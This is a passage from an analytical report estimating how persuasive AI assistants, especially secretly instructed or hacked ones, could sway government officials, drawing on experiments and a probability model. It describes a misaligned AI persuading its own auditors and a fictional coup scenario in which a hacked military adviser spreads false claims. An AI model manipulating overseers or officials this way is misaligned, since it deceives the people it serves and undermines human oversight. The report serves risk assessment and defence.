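| AI, experiment 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| AI, experiment 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | | 48% |
| AI, experiment 4 | 140 Prolific members | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| Human, experiment 4 | 123 Prolific members | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

Students learned which AI to trust only when they saw the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. In the second experiment, some students rated the unhelpful AI as wrong more often than the helpful one, but they followed it just as readily.

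The first two experiments ended with a question that the student was unsure about. The third ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. When the AI had a good record and students had seen the right answers, it still talked two thirds of them out of a correct answer. The researchers had picked questions that many people get wrong, so this confidence may have been little more than a strong hunch. An official who has run a programme for years has better grounds for her confidence in it.

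In the fourth experiment, a helpful record made a large difference for the AI (90% versus 55%) but not for human advisers (51% versus 45%). Jones and colleagues had expected this, partly because people who have to argue for the right answer may not know enough to explain it well.

The AI's 35-point gap combines a gain from the helpful record and a loss from the mixed one. In the mixed group, the AI won 74% of first conversations, before it had any record. Measured from there, the helpful record added 16 points and the mixed record subtracted 19. The 16-point gain is uncertain because it comes from an exploratory analysis. The comparison the researchers planned in advance showed no significant rise from the first conversation to the last (83% to 90%). They conclude that people tend to trust AI from the start and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes.

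Officials often don't get to see an assistant's mistakes. A commander may know by evening whether its advice was right, but a minister who cancels a weapons programme, like the participants who received no feedback, will never find out what would have happened if she had kept it. She can check the assistant on small factual matters, and it may be reliably right about those. Someone who controlled the assistant could leave it accurate on those matters for months and have it mislead her on one decision that she can't check.

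### Informed people who would not be moved

Doctors and students changed their answers easily, but some well-informed people hardly changed their views after months of argument. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival with 80 experts on such threats and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. They exchanged arguments for four months and had incentives to make them persuasive, but neither group materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

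In a follow-up in 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI and asked them to find out why. After about two months, the median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The institute reported that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

These projects are evidence that informed people can keep their view after hearing the best opposing arguments. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so they were probably unusually hard to persuade. The question also can't be settled by any event before 2100.

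All of the persuaders were human. An AI might have done better, but its main advantage in the 2026 contests was making more claims than a human could in a few minutes. Over several months, humans have time to make every claim they want.

The difference between the forecasters and the doctors probably has more to do with the question than with the person. A forecaster who has thought about AI risk for years already has a firm opinion on that question. A radiologist knows a great deal about scans but has no opinion about a particular patient until she sees that patient's scan. Many officials' decisions resemble the radiologist's. A judge, for example, may have settled views on sentencing but none on a defendant she met this morning.

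### Who took part in the national-security experiments

Generals and intelligence analysts also have to judge new cases quickly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied over-reliance on AI by giving participants a national-security identification task with advice from a human or an AI. They sampled 9,000 adults to represent the general populations of nine countries, rather than national-security professionals.

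Earlier research found that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise, which would help protect a commander. A survey can only ask people to imagine those stakes, and it can't reproduce a commander's training or the staff who would challenge a wrong identification.

The US Army's research laboratory has also studied members of the public. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people on Prolific to predict whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation that was neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Written explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not measurably change.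 Experiments of this kind on serving soldiers are rare.

### Does knowing about AI protect people?

The clearest result from Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment is that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little more tended to over-rely on it. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI could therefore leave an official more prone to over-reliance than no course would, if it increased her trust in AI without teaching her enough to question it.

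The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people who were familiar with language models were persuaded as much as everyone else.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, compared trained and untrained people directly. Their tutorial has participants play the part of a language model as it goes through its training, and shows them along the way how its answers can become biased or manipulative. In December 2025, 274 Americans from Prolific either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then dealt with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which did one of three things:

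- asked for a donation to Save the Children
- asked for money without giving any particular cause
- recommended hotels, some of them marked as "Featured"

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, where persuasion meant paying or choosing the featured hotel. If half of the untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of the trained people would be. The interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be tiny.

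The trained group was less likely to be persuaded in all three situations, including the appeal from a real charity. The tutorial may have made people more reluctant in general rather than better at telling good requests from bad ones. Among people who paid, however, the trained ones gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no cause. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lower trust doesn't explain the difference.

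The study did not test whether the tutorial protects people's opinions, because none of the chatbots argued about a policy or a disputed fact. Its participants were not professionals, and they used the chatbot soon after the lesson. An official might consult an assistant about a contract months after taking such a course.

People can also notice that an AI has influenced them without knowing whether it helped. This apparently happened in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, in which 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Both the 65 students who became more accurate and the 26 who became less accurate rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

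Warnings about a particular answer may work better than general lessons. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three language models. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), which is about half as much as wrong advice had lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan.

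The researchers had planted the errors, which probably made them easier for the other models to catch than a mistake all the models share. A department could also have other models check a chatbot's briefing, but this check would miss a one-sided choice of true facts.

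## Estimating the effect on one official and on a group

No study has followed a conversation between an AI and a senior official through to the official's decision. Experiments have measured parts of that process, mostly with online panels. A rough estimate has to combine their results and rely on assumptions for the rest.

### From a message to an outcome

A persuader who wants to change an outcome through one official needs six things to happen:

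1. The argument reaches her.
2. She stays in the conversation long enough to take it in.
3. Her opinion shifts.
4. Some of the shift remains when she decides.
5. What remains is enough to change her decision.
6. Her decision settles the outcome.

The chance that all six happen is

contact × attention × chance that her decision changes × chance that it settles the outcome

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The third factor combines the shift, its retention and the passage from opinion to act. Suppose a minister will cancel a programme if her support for it is below 50 out of 100 on the day she decides. The persuader doesn't know exactly where her support will stand, so he treats it as a bell curve. Lowering her support by a few points pushes a slice of the curve below 50, and the size of that slice is the chance that he has changed her decision. The slice is large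 if the curve is centred near 50 and tiny if it is centred near 80.

In the cautious example below, a lobby group's chatbot writes uninvited to a minister about a programme she has run for years, and she decides at least five months later. In the generous example, a minister asks the assistant she uses every day about a choice she has never faced before, and she decides that afternoon. Someone has secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

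| Step | Cautious example | Generous example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 10% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Attention | 10% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| Immediate shift | 3 points (assumed) | 13 points (measured on panels) |
| Retention | 14% (measured on panels) | 100% (assumed, as she decides the same day) |
| Chance that what remains changes her decision | 0.15% (assumed) | 24% (assumed) |
| Chance that her decision settles the outcome | 10% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) |
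| **Chance of changing the outcome** | **about 1 in 670,000** | **8.6%, about 1 in 12** |

The cautious shift of 3 points is the panel effect of about 13 points, reduced in the proportion that probability theory suggested for a firm belief compared with a loose one. After five months or more, 0.42 of those points remain. If the minister's support is centred at 80 with a standard deviation of 15, that moves 0.15% of the curve below 50:

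0.10 × 0.10 × 0.0015 × 0.10 = 0.0000015

In the generous example, her support is centred at exactly 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 13-point shift raises the chance that she decides the persuader's way from 50% to 74%:

0.50 × 0.90 × 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.086

The two results differ by a factor of more than 50,000, and the persuader's skill explains little of that. An elite debater with the same access as the assistant would have an effect of about 8 points instead of 13, which would lower the generous result only from 8.6% to 5.8%. Contact and attention account for a factor of 45, while the minister's starting view and the delay before she decides account for most of the rest. AI changes the odds mainly because, unlike a debater, it is available whenever she has a question.

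The generous figure also applies only if someone already controls the assistant. If the chance of that is 1%, the result falls to about 1 in 1,200. Errors in the formula's four factors multiply, so if each factor were double its true value, the result would be 16 times too high.

### Checking the chain against officials and professionals

None of the inputs in the table comes from officials or professionals. The evidence on those groups covers several steps of the chain at once, so we can use it to check the chain.

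The Brazilian mayors studied by Hjort and colleagues are the closest match. Attending a session on reminder letters made a municipality about 10 points more likely to be sending them over a year later. That one figure includes the shift in belief, its retention, the decision and whether the decision took effect. If it replaces those steps in the generous example, the result is

0.50 × 0.90 × 0.103 = 4.6%

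This is about half the original estimate. It suggests the generous example isn't absurd for a cheap policy with few opponents, but it doesn't support using the same figure for a harder decision.

The assumed 24% chance of a changed decision is also close to the rate at which the American radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, which was about 30% in two of the three formats. Some of them would have made the same mistakes without the AI, so the comparison supports the assumption a little less than it seems to.

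The chain's more basic weakness is that it assumes people act differently only after their opinion changes. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, signatures rose mostly among people who already agreed. With an official who already agrees, the persuader can skip the third and fourth steps, so the chance of a changed decision could be higher than the chain suggests.

Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing. Their AI's effects were comparable to those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, and in many cases larger, though the studies varied a great deal. Because all eight of their strategies worked about equally well, they suspect that the main obstacle to getting people to act is getting them to engage in the first place. This is consistent with the chain, in which most attempts to persuade an official would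 fail at contact or attention.

### Any one of fifty, or one in particular

The estimates so far are for influencing one particular official. As with the 200 legislators, the odds are much better when the persuader needs any one member of a group, for example to leak a document or block a unanimous decision.

Suppose each of 50 officials has a 2% chance of being moved, and that the chances are independent. A 2% chance is roughly what the generous example gives, before asking whether her decision settles anything, if there is a one-in-five chance that someone controls the assistant. The chance that at least one official is moved is

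1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

The chance that at least five are moved is only about 0.3%. The chance that three named officials are all moved is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or 1 in 125,000. A persuader who can use anyone will probably succeed, and one who needs three particular people almost certainly won't, although each official is equally easy to persuade in both cases.

A persuader who can choose among officials can also target those closest to undecided. In the generous example, one point of shift changes the decision about 2% of the time, compared with 0.36% in the cautious example. Finding such people takes information that outsiders may not have, and the official who is easiest to persuade may have little power. Even so, an estimate for the average official understates the risk to a group when persuading any one member is enough.

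Institutions already reduce this risk by requiring more than one person to agree. If a payment needs two signatures and each signatory has an independent 2% chance of being persuaded, the chance that both are persuaded is 0.04%. Panels of judges and cabinet committees give similar protection as long as their members form their views separately.

### When officials share an adviser

The outcomes for the 50 officials are not independent if they all use the same AI system. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone controls the system, and that each official then has a 10% chance of being moved. Each official's overall chance is still 2%, and the average number moved is still one.

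| Event | Independent chances | Shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| One named official moved | 2% | 2% |
| At least one of 50 moved | 64% | 20% |
| At least five of 50 moved | 0.3% | 11% |
| Three named officials all moved | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

When officials share an adviser, it is less likely that any of them is persuaded, but far more likely that many are persuaded together. Sharing also weakens the two-signature rule, because the chance that both signatories are persuaded rises from 0.04% to 0.2%. A persuader who needs a majority would much prefer that officials share an adviser.

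Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, includes a fictional scenario of this kind. An army relies on several AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. Nobody seriously resists. The hacked adviser gives each person the same false belief about what the others think, and doesn't need to persuade anyone to like the coup.

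Sharing also creates a weakness for the attacker. If fifty people receive the same false claim, any one of them can notice the error and warn the rest. In the experiments on advisers' track records, people who saw that an AI had been wrong trusted it much less. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when nobody has time to compare answers, and against a one-sided selection of true facts, which contains no error to notice.

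Two departments that buy assistants from different companies aren't guaranteed independent advice either, because both products may run on the same underlying model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly argue that buying autonomous weapons from several manufacturers isn't enough if they all rely on one developer's AI.

### Why the effects might reach officials

AI has already outperformed professional persuaders in the medium that officials use to consult an assistant. Officials consult it in private, often before hearing from anyone else, and no rival adviser sees the answer. Many government decisions also involve new cases on which the official has no settled view, and when such a case is close, a shift of a few points may be enough to change the decision. The little evidence that compares officials with the public suggests that both respond to new information in much the same way.

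*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. Before the conversation, one group saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent and gave its instructions word for word, and a banner stayed on the screen throughout. The trial used 60 British policy positions on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier research, so the result may not carry over to issues on which chatbots are less persuasive.

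In the conspiracy trials, by contrast, a warning made no clear difference. If disclosure does help, it won't help an official whose AI assistant is following someone else's secret instructions.

Some officials can't avoid the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the case of people who audit AI systems. If such a system had goals its developers didn't intend, it could use persuasion to influence the auditors' judgement. Most outsiders fail to reach an official or get their attention, but the system would be almost certain to do both, because the auditor's job is to read what it writes.

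### Why they might not

Officials act mostly on subjects they know, where they have already heard the main arguments. American voters in 2024 had also heard the main arguments, and their views shifted by only 2 or 3 points. The experts and superforecasters who argued about AI risk for months hardly changed their views. The starting figure of 13 points is probably too high for a question that divides a cabinet, because it comes from issues chosen for being easy to argue.

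When a decision takes a long time, persuasion is less likely to change it because the effect fades, rival advisers make their own case, and the official has to justify the decision in public. If the official would be penalized for acting, the change in opinion also has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

Most attempts would not get that far. Hackenburg and colleagues note that logins and identity checks limit who can reach people on digital platforms, and they expect these controls to tighten as AI becomes more capable. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as AI-written. The researchers consider the evidence for this weak, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

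### Where the two cases part

Both cases can be right, because they describe different decisions. The generous example fits an unfamiliar, evenly balanced choice that one person makes the same day after consulting a compromised assistant. The cautious example fits a long-running policy with known arguments and many people watching. The disagreement is about how often each kind occurs, and that depends on facts that researchers could find out:

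- how many consequential decisions are close calls on unfamiliar subjects
- whether officials consult an assistant before or after they hear from their own advisers
- how long they usually wait before deciding
- who can change the assistant's instructions, and whether anyone would notice
- whether AI conversations move officials on their own subjects as little as the theory of firm beliefs predicts

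Departments could answer the second and third questions from their own records, by comparing when staff talked to an assistant with when the decisions were made. Security audits would address the fourth, and only the last needs an experiment on officials.

The first question probably matters most. A senior official makes many more small decisions than famous ones, and the small ones get less scrutiny. The typical landmark decision is probably closer to the cautious example, while a fair number of urgent or technical decisions with serious consequences are probably closer to the generous one, though no one has counted them.

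### Who would gain

Hackenburg and colleagues expect two groups to gain influence if AI outperforms human experts at persuasion. The first is whoever can get and use the best systems, which in practice could mean large companies, political campaigns and states. These actors already employ professional persuaders, and in text campaigns they could now use AI to replace those persuaders, not just assist them. The second is the companies that supply the models, because they decide what their models will argue for.

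The researchers also think AI could spread influence more widely, since cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. People might also end up better informed, depending on what AI replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and some models in the 2026 contests were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

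For officials in particular, the chain suggests that the small charity gains less than it might hope, because it usually lacks access to the minister and a better argument doesn't provide that. A firm whose lobbyists already see her can bring the better argument to the next meeting, and the company behind her AI assistant has more access than either the charity or the firm.

How much influence a group needs depends on what it wants. Some coups have succeeded with very few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

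These numbers include only the people who acted. The coups also depended on everyone else with weapons holding back, and the three researchers list possible reasons they did, including fear of bloodshed, confusion about what was happening and a belief that the coup was popular. An officer who does nothing takes less risk at first than one who joins in, so persuading people to stand aside may be easier. The selection arithmetic applies here too, because one willing soldier may be able to substitute for another, but not for the commander of the troops around the palace.

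Persuasion is a minor part of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument. Their main concern is that, with AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, a leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him and no longer need to win people over. He would first have to get officials to approve those systems, and officials may be easiest to persuade on unfamiliar technical decisions like these.

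They are also unsure how far AI will surpass humans at persuasion and strategy. Because one person's exclusive control of these abilities could be dangerous, they recommend that developers make them public where possible and otherwise share them with a range of people, such as auditors, legislators from different parties and journalists. This would help opponents of a would-be autocrat answer his arguments, but it would not remove the suppliers' influence. Reducing that influence requires several independent suppliers, and officials who don't all ask the same one.
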